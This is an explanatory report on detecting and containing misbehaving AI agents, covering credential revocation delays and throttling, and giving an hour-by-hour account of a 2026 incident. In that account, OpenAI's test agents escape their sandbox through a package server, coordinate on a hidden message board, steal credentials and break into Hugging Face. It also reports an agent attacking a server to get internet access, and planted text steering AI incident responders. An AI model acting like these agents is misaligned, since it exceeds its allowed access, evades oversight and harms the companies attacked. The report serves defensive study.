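The obvious argument for automation is speed, because software can act on an alert within seconds at any hour and no person can do that reliably. The argument has become stronger as attackers have adopted AI. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a November alert in which CISA warned that AI attack tools let intruders work faster, target more organisations and try a greater variety of paths, even though their techniques and the flaws they exploit are the same as before. The alert concerns outside attackers, but a hijacked internal agent would give them the same speed and a better starting point, inside the company.

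The number of alerts matters at least as much. In the earlier example, a company with 30,000 agents has 300 false alarms a day. If each takes 30 minutes to check, that is 150 hours of work a day, or full-time work for about 19 people on eight-hour shifts. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments. Painter attributed this to the volume of data.

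If software paused each of the same 300 agents for half an hour, the company would lose only 150 of its 720,000 agent-hours a day, or about 0.02%. This assumes that each pause affects only one agent. If a single false alarm caused a half-hour shutdown of a service that all 30,000 agents depend on, the company would lose 15,000 agent-hours, a hundred times as much as from all the day's individual pauses.

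Automation also avoids delays caused by social awkwardness. A junior engineer on night duty may hesitate to halt a senior colleague's experiment on thin evidence. An automatic rule that everyone agreed on beforehand stops the experiment without anyone having to take the blame, though people may start assigning blame after the rule has stopped the wrong experiment a few times.

### Lost evidence and staged alarms

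An automatic stop can destroy information that responders need to understand an incident. When software kills a process, anything the process held only in working memory is usually lost, possibly including credentials the agent had collected or the addresses of other agents it had started. Responders may then stop one agent and miss the rest. Freezing the machine and copying its memory before shutting it down preserves more, but it takes longer, and someone has to build the tools for it in advance. The October practices list collecting and retaining evidence just before shutting down undesired activity, although the two may conflict in an emergency.

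Stopping an agent can also warn a human who has hijacked it, and the hijacker may switch to another stolen credential. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder until they know every way the intruder can get in. Watching is risky with an agent that works at machine speed, and it makes sense only if the agent can't reach anything valuable in the meantime.

Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If a suspicious log entry is enough to disconnect a server, anyone who can plant such an entry can disconnect the server. An outsider who wants to disrupt a company might find this easier than getting past its defences.

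### How often AI responders stop the wrong thing

The best test of this problem so far is *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), which put AI models in the role of incident responder. Each simulated incident began with a phishing email. The attacker, also an AI model, used the stolen credentials, moved to other machines, accessed data and tried to send it out. The responder could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts. It had 15 steps, and the attack advanced while it investigated. Some of the evidence contained text planted to mislead the responder.

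Barnes ran four models on 40 incidents each and counted a run as a false positive if the model took at least one containment action against the wrong target. The last column below is calculated from the two before it:

| Model | First containment action (average step) | Runs with any containment | Runs with a wrong action | Wrong action, if it acted at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
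| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

When they acted, all the models identified the real threat, but they also acted against machines, domains or accounts that were not part of it. Roughly three in ten containment actions hit the wrong target. Three of the four models took more than half of their actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target, and DeepSeek took 46% of its actions that way.

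Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and had the lowest false positive rate. That rate is lower partly because Sonnet took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents, so it couldn't hit the wrong target in them, although all 40 contained a real attack. When it did act, it made a mistake in 18 of 25 runs, compared with 33 of 40 for GPT-5.2. Investigating for longer therefore seems to have improved accuracy somewhat, but by less than the overall false positive rates suggest.

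The scoring also had no penalty for failing to contain the attack. A correct action earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, with a cap on the total penalty. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score even though it took wrong actions in 65% of its runs. In a real company, those actions would have taken legitimate services offline along with the threat. Barnes warns that the score alone is not enough to judge whether a model is fit for use.

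Planted text that crudely told the models to ignore previous instructions rarely worked, but text written to fit the context affected their actions in 15% to 25% of cases. This is direct evidence that an attacker could steer an automatic responder.

These results don't establish how well AI responders work now. All four models are old. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI alone has released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Barnes also didn't test human responders, who might have made as many mistakes under the same pressure. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to try them. The simulation counted steps instead of minutes, so it doesn't show how quickly an AI responder would act in real time.

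The habit may not be easy to train away. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the simulated incidents. After training, it contained something in 75% of runs and made a wrong move in 70%, which was no clear improvement on Sonnet 4.5.

### Splitting the decision

Software that makes mistakes can still be useful if the company limits what it may do on its own. Pausing a single agent briefly causes so little disruption that a monitor can order it on weak evidence. Isolating a production server is more disruptive, and the OpenSec models' record is a reason to ask a person first and proceed without approval only if nobody answers. Deleting an agent's machine destroys evidence and can almost always wait.

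The choice of trigger also matters. A fixed rule, such as ending a test if an agent makes an unexpected internet connection, is predictable and can't be manipulated by planted text. An AI monitor can recognise misbehaviour that no rule anticipated, but it can also make mistakes or be tricked. According to Johnson, the October practices caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models in a test. The experts CyberScoop consulted favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

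People who review automatic pauses need enough time to check each one. If 300 paused agents wait for review every day, staff may start releasing them without looking, and the pause then delays a misbehaving agent by half an hour without stopping it. Releasing agents automatically after a fixed time, as in Zou and colleagues' quarantine, would at least make it explicit that the pause is only a delay. The company could then have people review just the agents that the monitor flags again.

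### Legal deadlines for reporting

The law also sets deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but they are much longer than OpenAI's half hour for ruling out a real problem. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days.

An operational deadline limits how long an agent can go on acting, while a reporting deadline requires the company to tell the authorities about the incident, so that they can warn others, look for a pattern or investigate the company. A company could let an agent run for two days and still report it on time, or break the law by not reporting an agent that it stopped within ten minutes.

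A reporting deadline does little to speed up detection either, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. It may indirectly speed up the decision to stop an agent. A company that has to tell a regulator when it received an alert and when it acted has a reason to record both times and keep the gap between them short.

A much shorter legal deadline might backfire. In the first hours, the people who know enough to write a report are usually also trying to contain the agent, and they don't yet know what it did. A brief first notice with a fuller account later would take less of their time. According to Zurier, the FBI says it wants to streamline reporting so that potential intrusions reach people who can respond at once. This suggests that very early notices could be useful, because other companies may have the same intruder, or the same agent's messages, in their own systems.

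## Cutting off access and limiting what an agent can reach

After someone decides to stop an agent, every service that accepts its credentials has to start refusing them. This can take seconds or hours, depending on the credential, or months if responders overlook one.

### Process, account and token

An agent runs as a process on a machine, signs in to services through an account, and holds tokens that it receives when it signs in. Responders can act on any of these, but each action leaves a gap:

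| Action | Effect | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | This copy of the agent stops running | Other agents it has started, and any credentials it has passed on |
| Disable the account | The agent can't sign in or get new tokens | Tokens it already holds |
| Revoke a token | Services that check for revocation refuse it | The agent's other tokens, and services that don't check |

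Killing an agent's process is a good first step if responders know where it is running, but it doesn't revoke credentials the agent has shared. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents posted credentials on a message board for other agents to use.

Disabling an agent's account may not end its access immediately, depending on how services check tokens. Many tokens are self-contained. The issuer (the system that handles sign-ins) writes into the token who holds it, what the holder may do and when it expires, then adds a digital signature. Any service can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, which makes the check fast. But a service that checks nothing else will accept the token until it expires, even if the account has been disabled.

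A token's signature stays genuine because it proves only that the issuer once made the statement. Nobody can unsign a token already in circulation (API Evangelist, 2026), so revoking it means giving the service newer information than the token contains.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a technical standard for cancelling tokens, describes two ways to cut off access. A token can be a reference number that the service must check with the issuer on every request, which adds a query each time but lets the issuer revoke the token at once. Alternatively, the issuer can provide short-lived access tokens along with a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token keeps working until it expires unless the issuer can revoke that too.

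### Delays documented by cloud providers

Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, but its continuous access evaluation (CAE) can end access sooner. When an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's sessions, the token issuer notifies participating services, which then refuse the user's tokens even if they have not expired. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time, but says the notice can take up to 15 minutes to spread.

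Amazon's cloud service, AWS, instead checks the permissions of temporary credentials at every use, although the credentials stay valid until they expire, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. Responders can therefore make an agent's credential useless before it expires by removing its permissions. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that this also takes time, because the change has to travel between data centres around the world and some systems may keep using a stored copy of the old rules for a while.

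The table adds figures from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*:

| Provider and action | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: disable an account, service with CAE | near real time, up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft: disable an account, service without CAE | until the token expires, one hour by default |
| Microsoft: change group membership or an access policy | up to a day (two hours for some policy changes) |
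| Google Cloud: change a policy | typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud: change group membership | typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| AWS: change permissions | a few minutes |

An agent can still act for hours after responders remove it from a group of administrators, so they may wrongly believe they have cut it off. Google Cloud says that removing a member from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding one. Microsoft advises administrators to also revoke the user's sessions when a change has to apply immediately.

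The providers describe these delays but don't publish measurements, so it isn't clear how often a two-minute change takes seven minutes or more. Two minutes is far shorter than criminals' average breakout time, but an agent that makes three requests per second can make 360 requests in two minutes.

CAE also doesn't cover guest accounts, and some applications don't support it. Microsoft says that without CAE, Azure DevOps, its service where companies store code, could take up to an hour to react to a deleted account. Agents often use service accounts, which Microsoft calls service principals. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses using CAE to revoke these accounts' tokens early.

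Tokens in CAE sessions can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft relies on the notices to end access when necessary. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without affecting security, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. Whether CAE cuts off access sooner on average depends on how often the notices fail. An ordinary one-hour token has half an hour left on average when someone disables the account. Suppose a CAE notice takes 15 minutes, and a 28-hour token has 14 hours left on average if the notice fails. CAE then cuts off access sooner on average only if fewer than about 1.8% of notices fail.

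### A one-hour token and a long-lived key

Suppose a company decides at 2 p.m. to stop an agent and immediately disables its account. The agent holds a one-hour token issued at 1:40 p.m., and services check only the token's signature and expiry. The agent has also copied another program's key, which never expires.

The token works until 2:40 p.m. whether or not responders know about it. If they know about the key, they can cancel it, and it will stop working two minutes later, well before the token does. If they don't know about the key, it works until the company next replaces its keys, which on a 90-day schedule is 45 days away on average.

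If responders find 95% of such keys, the mean cut-off time is

0.95 × 2 minutes + 0.05 × 45 days ≈ 54 hours

compared with half an hour for the token. A long-lived key is therefore faster to cut off in most cases and far slower on average, because of the few that responders miss. Expiry is valuable mainly because nobody has to find the credential first.

A short-lived access token loses its advantage if the agent can renew it. According to Microsoft Tech Community, a refresh token can last 14 days or more. Disabling the right account prevents renewal, but an agent that has stolen a refresh token for another account can keep renewing its access until someone notices, so a one-hour lifetime is little better than a long-lived key in that case.

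Credential lifetimes also vary within one provider. At AWS, credentials for a role (a set of permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily) last one hour by default, and administrators can extend this to 12 hours, according to the AWS security blog. Temporary AWS credentials of all types can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, so a responder who assumes that they all expire within an hour could be wrong by more than a day.

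### Finding every credential

Responders have to deal with every credential the agent has used, read or created. Some are easy to find in logs, such as the token the company issued to the agent. Others may be in a file the agent opened for a different reason, or belong to an account it set up itself.

The number of credentials makes this difficult. If all 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read had been working credentials, and responders had a 99.9% chance of finding and cancelling each one, they would still have had a 62% chance of missing at least one. With that many, replacing every credential the agent could have read may be safer than trying to work out which ones it did read.

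New credentials can also appear after a clean-up. On July 5 and 6, 2026, OpenAI took its compromised package server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the server. On July 9, agents obtained one-year access tokens from the rebuilt server. Their later attempts to gain administrator privileges failed, but the incident shows why responders have to close the source of new credentials before cancelling the old ones.

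The same order matters at AWS. When responders revoke a role's sessions, AWS blocks existing sessions and any that start within about the next 30 seconds, because the change takes time to spread. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says sessions started after that are unaffected, so an agent that can still take on the role can start a new one. The block also doesn't apply to long-term keys.

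Losing an issuer's signing key is especially serious, because whoever holds it can make new tokens that services accept as genuine. Cancelling those tokens one by one is pointless, so responders have to replace the key, which also invalidates the tokens of everyone else who relies on it. An agent can also get new tokens through accounts it has created. The clean-up of July 20 removed 22 such administrator accounts at OpenAI.

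### Shared credentials and precise cuts

Cancelling a shared credential can be very disruptive. AWS warns that revoking a role's sessions locks out everyone using the role and that users may lose unsaved work. If 500 programs share a role and each loses ten minutes of work, stopping one agent loses about 83 hours in total. Responders may hesitate over a loss that large, so a shared credential can lengthen decision time as well as cut-off time.

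AWS also lets responders block only one session, provided they can identify it. This can be difficult if an agent uses one role to take on another, because the session name can change at each step. A company can attach a "source identity" to the session at the start, which stays the same when the agent changes roles. If each agent has its own source identity, the company can follow an agent from role to role and block only that agent.

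Responders can cut off access faster if the company has prepared. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke user access* relies on a rule, written in advance, that denies all access, so responders only have to apply it to the right user. AWS also recommends automating all the steps. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens with one request. This would help when responders know the account but not how many tokens it has. They would still need to find any other accounts the agent had used.

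### Slowing an agent before any alert

Responders can do nothing before the first alert, which may come months after the first unwanted action. Measures that are always in place limit what an agent can do in that time, and they differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Measure | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Limits on new connections | Tests with real worms on a network of 16 machines |
| Isolating agents' tools | Trials by Zhang and colleagues, in which it stopped a self-spreading attack from persisting |
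| Least privilege | Calculations on a map of a real organisation |
| Isolating the best-connected machines | Computer simulation |
| Separate networks | AISI's tests on a divided network, with no undivided one for comparison |
| Short-lived credentials | Providers' documentation of how they work |

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The bug-fixing agent described earlier could then access one repository and request a build, but could not access the tokens stored on the build server. Heat-ray's results suggest that many of the permissions companies grant are unnecessary.

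Short-lived credentials limit what an agent can reach, as well as reducing the time it takes to cut the agent off, because older tokens it finds will have expired. If a build server receives 100 tokens an hour and stores them all, it holds 100 working tokens when each lasts an hour and 1,200 when each lasts 12 hours.

If a company's systems are split into separate networks, an agent in one network has to find a way into another before it can reach anything there. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run on AISI's Zero Energy range, which is divided this way. The division may have slowed the model down, but nobody has published how long it takes on an undivided version of the same network.

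A service connected to two separated networks can let an agent cross from one to the other. OpenAI's test environment had no direct access to the internet, but its package server did, and the agents got out through that server. A map of permitted connections would have shown that the server linked the two networks, even though it was meant to keep them apart.

### The virus throttle

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed a way to slow worms without recognising them. An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as possible, while a healthy one contacts new machines at a much lower rate and mostly returns to those it has used recently. Limiting the rate of new contacts should therefore slow a worm without affecting normal traffic.

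In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003), Twycross and Williamson describe a program they built at Hewlett-Packard to limit how quickly a computer can connect to new machines. It keeps a list of the last five machines contacted and lets through any connection to them. Connections to other machines join a queue, from which the throttle releases one destination per second. If 100 attempts are waiting, it blocks all further connections. A false alarm usually causes only a short delay, because the throttle refuses connections only when the queue is full.

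They measured how long it took to stop real worms and a harmless test program:

| Program | Attempts per second | Time until stopped | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120–200 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The times for the slower programs follow from the design. If a program tries r new machines per second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 per second and reaches 100 after

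100/(r − 1) seconds

At 20 attempts per second, this gives 5.3 seconds, close to the measured time. At Code Red's rate of six per second, it gives 20 seconds, by which time an infected machine would have reached about 25 addresses. So few addresses were vulnerable that the machine would almost never have infected another.

The throttle stops infections from leaving a machine but doesn't prevent them from arriving, so its effect depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated each experiment ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to the infection times. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With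 throttles on every machine, it didn't spread.

Putting throttles on only some of the machines did more to reduce the worm's traffic, which can overload a network. Throttles on half of the machines cut that traffic by more than half, and throttles on three quarters cut it by about 90%.

The throttle hardly affected normal work. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems, and it never flagged legitimate connections as a worm in recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network. These were preliminary results from 2003, when people rather than agents generated much of the traffic. An agent that installs software or searches many repositories might fill the throttle's queue during ordinary work.

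A program can also stay below the limit by contacting one new machine per second. At that rate, it never builds up a queue but can contact 3,600 machines in an hour. The limit on total contacts proposed by Sellke and colleagues would eventually catch it, but neither limit would catch an agent that already has information on where its credentials work.

For agents, it might work better to limit how many stored credentials each may read in an hour, or how many other agents it may contact for the first time, than to limit connections. To choose a number, a company would need records of its agents' normal behaviour, as Twycross and Williamson did for people's computers. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* suggests putting the limit on the messaging server, which would be relatively easy. A company whose agents communicate through one service could likewise limit them all there, without relying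 on software that an agent might be able to switch off.

### Which machines to isolate first

In *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, Wong and Tai (2026) simulated what happens when a company can protect only a few machines. In their networks, a few machines had many connections and most had few. An infected machine could infect its neighbours, and a cleaned machine could be infected again, like the cleaned agents in Zhang and colleagues' model.

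They compared the usual outbreak with one in which the 5% of machines with the most connections could neither catch the virus nor pass it on. They also simulated networks with different levels of protection:

| Scenario | Chance of infection per contact | Chance of recovery per step | Infected share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic protection | 15% | 3% | about 95% |
| Basic protection, best-connected 5% isolated | 15% | 3% | 60–70% |
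| Mixed: 30% hardened, 40% standard, 30% outdated | varies | varies | about 70% |
| Strong protection everywhere | 3% | 8% | 20–30% |

Isolating 5% of the machines worked about as well as the mixed scenario, in which 30% were hardened. Isolating 1% or 2% had almost no effect, and 3% was the smallest share that delayed the outbreak. Strong protection everywhere worked best because it made infection rarer and recovery faster.

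The simulation supports isolating the best-connected machines first, but it doesn't show how much the choice of machines matters, because Wong and Tai didn't compare it with isolating a random 5%. The networks were also small. In their illustrated example, 1% was a single machine, so the 3% threshold may not apply to a company with thousands of machines.

Blocking a minor link between two large parts of a network, the kind Heat-ray looks for, can achieve more than blocking a busy machine within one part, so the number of connections isn't always the best guide either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports results for agents that are consistent with Wong and Tai's.

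In a company, the best-connected machines are often the ones that everyone needs, such as a package server or a sign-in system. Wong and Tai describe their isolated machines as critical servers with enhanced protection, and protecting such servers is more realistic than disconnecting them. A company could restrict what each server accepts, keep its credentials elsewhere and monitor it more closely than other machines.

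### What six cyber security agencies recommend

The guidance that six national agencies released in May 2026 assumes that agents may behave unexpectedly. It advises companies to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by ASIS International, until security practices and tests mature. It also advises them to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and give agents more autonomy only as security controls improve.

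According to CISA's notice on the guidance, companies should not grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use several layers of defence and strong identity management. Strong identity management would make it easier to tell agents apart and cut off the right one. People should keep meaningful oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, according to a summary published by Mondaq.

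If an agent can only propose changes to code, or can delete files only by moving them to a folder from which staff can restore them, an unwanted action does less harm even if nobody notices it for a week. These limits don't help with stolen data, so a company might give an agent fairly free use of tools whose effects staff can undo, and restrict reading and sending confidential data much more tightly.

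These are recommendations, not test results. They are consistent with the models, in which spread slows when agents can reach less and have fewer contacts, but a company can't use them to estimate how much safety it gains from a given loss of efficiency.

### OpenAI's changes to its research systems

In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to the network and sandboxes (isolated environments) in which its research agents run. It is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, but for specific tasks they can use a service that provides stored copies of internet content.

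OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer. Two independent sets of network controls apply, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain within reach, and adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

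A second layer helps much more if it fails independently of the first. If two layers each fail against one attempt in 20, and do so independently, both fail against one in 400. But if both rely on the same package server, an agent that takes over the server may get past both at once, and the second layer then adds almost no protection.

To cut off agents faster, OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt tests across the whole company by workload type, agent type or task. Responders could then stop every copy of a misbehaving agent without looking for each one. They would still need to search for credentials, since a halted agent may have left some where another agent can find them.

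OpenAI was still making several of these changes when it announced them, and it gave no test results for the new network and sandbox controls. It plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly to test the controls. It did publish an early result for a different measure, which was to give agents in a hacking test the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. Their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This measure would make incidents rarer but wouldn't limit how far an agent could get once it had started.

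### The cost to useful work

Every limit on an agent's reach also makes some legitimate task slower or impossible. Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. Short-lived tokens can also interrupt an agent by expiring during a long task. Narrow permissions take staff time because someone has to work out what each agent needs and respond when it needs something else.

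How much these limits hinder an agent depends on its work. An agent that edits one program may work just as well without internet access, while one that searches for recent research becomes almost useless. OpenAI allows for this by applying its strictest rules to high-risk workloads and deciding case by case whether other workloads may fetch live pages.

Restrictions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. After looking for a solution for a long time, it tried to break into the package server to get a connection. OpenAI later found that agents were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

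Impossible tasks had a similar effect in the hacking test that led to the July incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A company that takes away an agent's access should therefore also take away the tasks that need that access, or let the agent report that it can't finish them.

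## The July 2026 OpenAI incident measured hour by hour

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of agents misbehaving inside a company, with published times for almost every stage. OpenAI released a table of events timed to the minute, Hugging Face released its own timeline, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research read the agents' messages and reasoning.

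In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software from the same package server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All times in this section are in UTC.

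### Warnings in May and June

On May 12, an agent left a note on the package server asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, which turned the server into a message board. On May 26, agents used the server to reach the internet for the first time. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access, almost eight weeks before the company stopped the tests.

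Agents gained administrator access to the server at 20:15 on June 26 and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. The next day, at most 28 hours after the agents gained access, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they wrongly advised that the run didn't need to stop.

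The agents kept their access for another eight days. OpenAI discovered it only because their heavy traffic knocked the server out late on July 4, so agents that generated less traffic might have kept their access longer. While restoring the server, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5, almost nine days after the agents had become administrators.

OpenAI took the server offline that day and rebuilt it. The on-call staff had known about the message board since June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the board or its significance. The repairs therefore dealt mainly with how agents had become administrators, and much less with their working together.

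### Back on the internet in 47 hours

The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on July 6. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon. An agent succeeded at 00:06 on July 8, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the server came online.

Even this overstates how well the repairs held, because OpenAI had paused its hacking tests and did not restart them until July 7. The earliest agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 that day. If the tests resumed around then, the repairs lasted only about three hours once agents were trying to get past them.

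The rebuild had also erased every message on the old board. By 16:01 on July 8, agents were writing to one another again, using a different method. OpenAI found that the research model had trained while agents had the earlier board and internet access, and that training had rewarded improvised collaboration. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model.

The epidemic models of AI agents assume that deleting the infectious text cures an agent. In the July incident, some of the behaviour seems to have got into the model's weights, where wiping a server can't remove it.

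### From one message to 1,200 agents

The board that agents used in the attack began at about 23:00 on July 8, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. METR counted how many agents joined it. The doubling times here are calculated from those counts:

| Time | Agents taking part | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 1 | – |
| 3 hours later | 53 | 31 minutes |
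| 6 hours later | 76 | almost 6 hours |
| End of July 13 | about 1,200 | about 29 hours |

For the first three hours, the board grew almost as fast as Code Red, which doubled every 23 minutes. A reproduction number worked out by fitting a logistic curve to these counts would mean very little.

One reason is that the logistic curve assumes a fixed population, but OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11. Much of the growth from 76 agents to 1,200 therefore reflects OpenAI's test schedule. Without the new batches, the board might have stopped growing after a day or two.

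Most of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve, looked for a way to cheat, and found the board on the package server. The spread resembled people falling ill from the same well more than people infecting one another. Nobody can say which agent infected which, so the number of new cases per case can't be calculated. Stopping the agent that wrote the first message would have left the message in place for the next agent to find.

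OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined were at most about 6% of the total. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they worked on a task. How soon an agent joined therefore depended partly on how quickly it ran out of legitimate ideas.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the drop at the end of the curve is not evidence of a successful response by the defenders.

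### How 700 agents joined the attack

The agents' switch to attacking Hugging Face is a better measure of how quickly they influenced one another, because many were already on the board when the attack began. METR looked at 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours. Early on July 11, one agent showed that Hugging Face's servers could be made to expose internal data. About 20% of agents on the board were already involved by then. More than 90% of the 533 soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Including later arrivals, the total was about 700.

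The agents could switch so quickly because they all read the same announcement. Cutting off one agent an hour after the discovery would not have helped, because hundreds of others already had the information by then.

Some agents had much more influence than others. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. METR identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. All 11 had stopped by early July 12, and attack-related activity then fell sharply. The drop fits the idea of isolating the best-connected machines first, but it isn't good evidence for it because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time.

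The agents also had rules for making decisions, with holds, vetoes and named owners for shared resources. These rules worked unevenly. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. A company that relies on a person to veto such a step would need the veto in place beforehand.

### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on July 27. Combining OpenAI's table with times from that timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives this sequence:

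| Time on July 11 | Stage | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | A server that processes datasets returns internal data | – |
| 05:04 | Stolen credentials appear on the message board | 26 minutes |
| 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| 19:53 | Agents gain full control of the underlying machine | 15 hours 15 minutes |
| 21:23 | They connect the machine to the company's private network | 16 hours 45 minutes |
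| 22:43 | They gain administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours 5 minutes |

(A cluster is a group of machines that run a company's software together.)

OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's times suggest they reached the administrator credential about six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI puts that step at around midnight, which would make the gap almost eight hours. The 13-hour figure seems to be longer because it includes the early hours of July 12, when agents showed they could also create and control programs on other clusters.

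The agents were not fast by the standards of human intruders. The average criminal in CrowdStrike's data reaches a second machine in 29 minutes. The first confirmation that the agents were running commands on several servers came at 17:58, almost two hours after their first command. They had been on the internet for more than three days before they got any data out of Hugging Face's servers.

noze reports about 17,600 recorded actions from July 9 to July 13, including early ones on another company's systems. Of these, 7,677 took place on July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. About 700 agents were involved, so each averaged only about 11 actions that day. The overall rate was high because many agents were working at once, and no single agent had to be especially quick.

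The agents reached several clusters with a stolen credential. It belonged to a shared service whose account someone had accidentally given far too many permissions. On an attack graph, this would be a single arrow from the credential to a large part of the company. That path had probably existed for years without anyone mapping it.

### How long Hugging Face took

Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on July 13, and the last recorded action came at 14:14. Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and cutting off access therefore took at most about 58 hours from the first leak.

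Hugging Face hasn't published the time of the first alert, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of those 58 hours passed before it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that connected separate warning signals. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts' severity stayed too low and nobody connected them in time. If so, most of the delay probably came before the decision to act.

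July 11 was a Saturday and July 13 a Monday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend coverage had been a problem.

In Schwartau's terms, the company's defences held for about 18 hours before the agents became administrators. Detection and reaction would have had to be more than three times as fast to prevent that. The first leak came three minutes after the upload of the malicious dataset, too soon for any reaction to prevent it.

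The investigation went faster than the response. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze the record of the agents' actions in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Cancelling only the credentials found that way would have left most of the stolen ones working.

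The damage was limited. noze reports that the agents reached five datasets of test solutions and read an internal database, but customers' models and datasets were unaffected. OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on July 19. How slow that was depends on which event counts as the start:

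| Start | Time until the alert on July 19 |
|---|---|
| Agents first use the package server to reach the internet, May 26 | 54 days |
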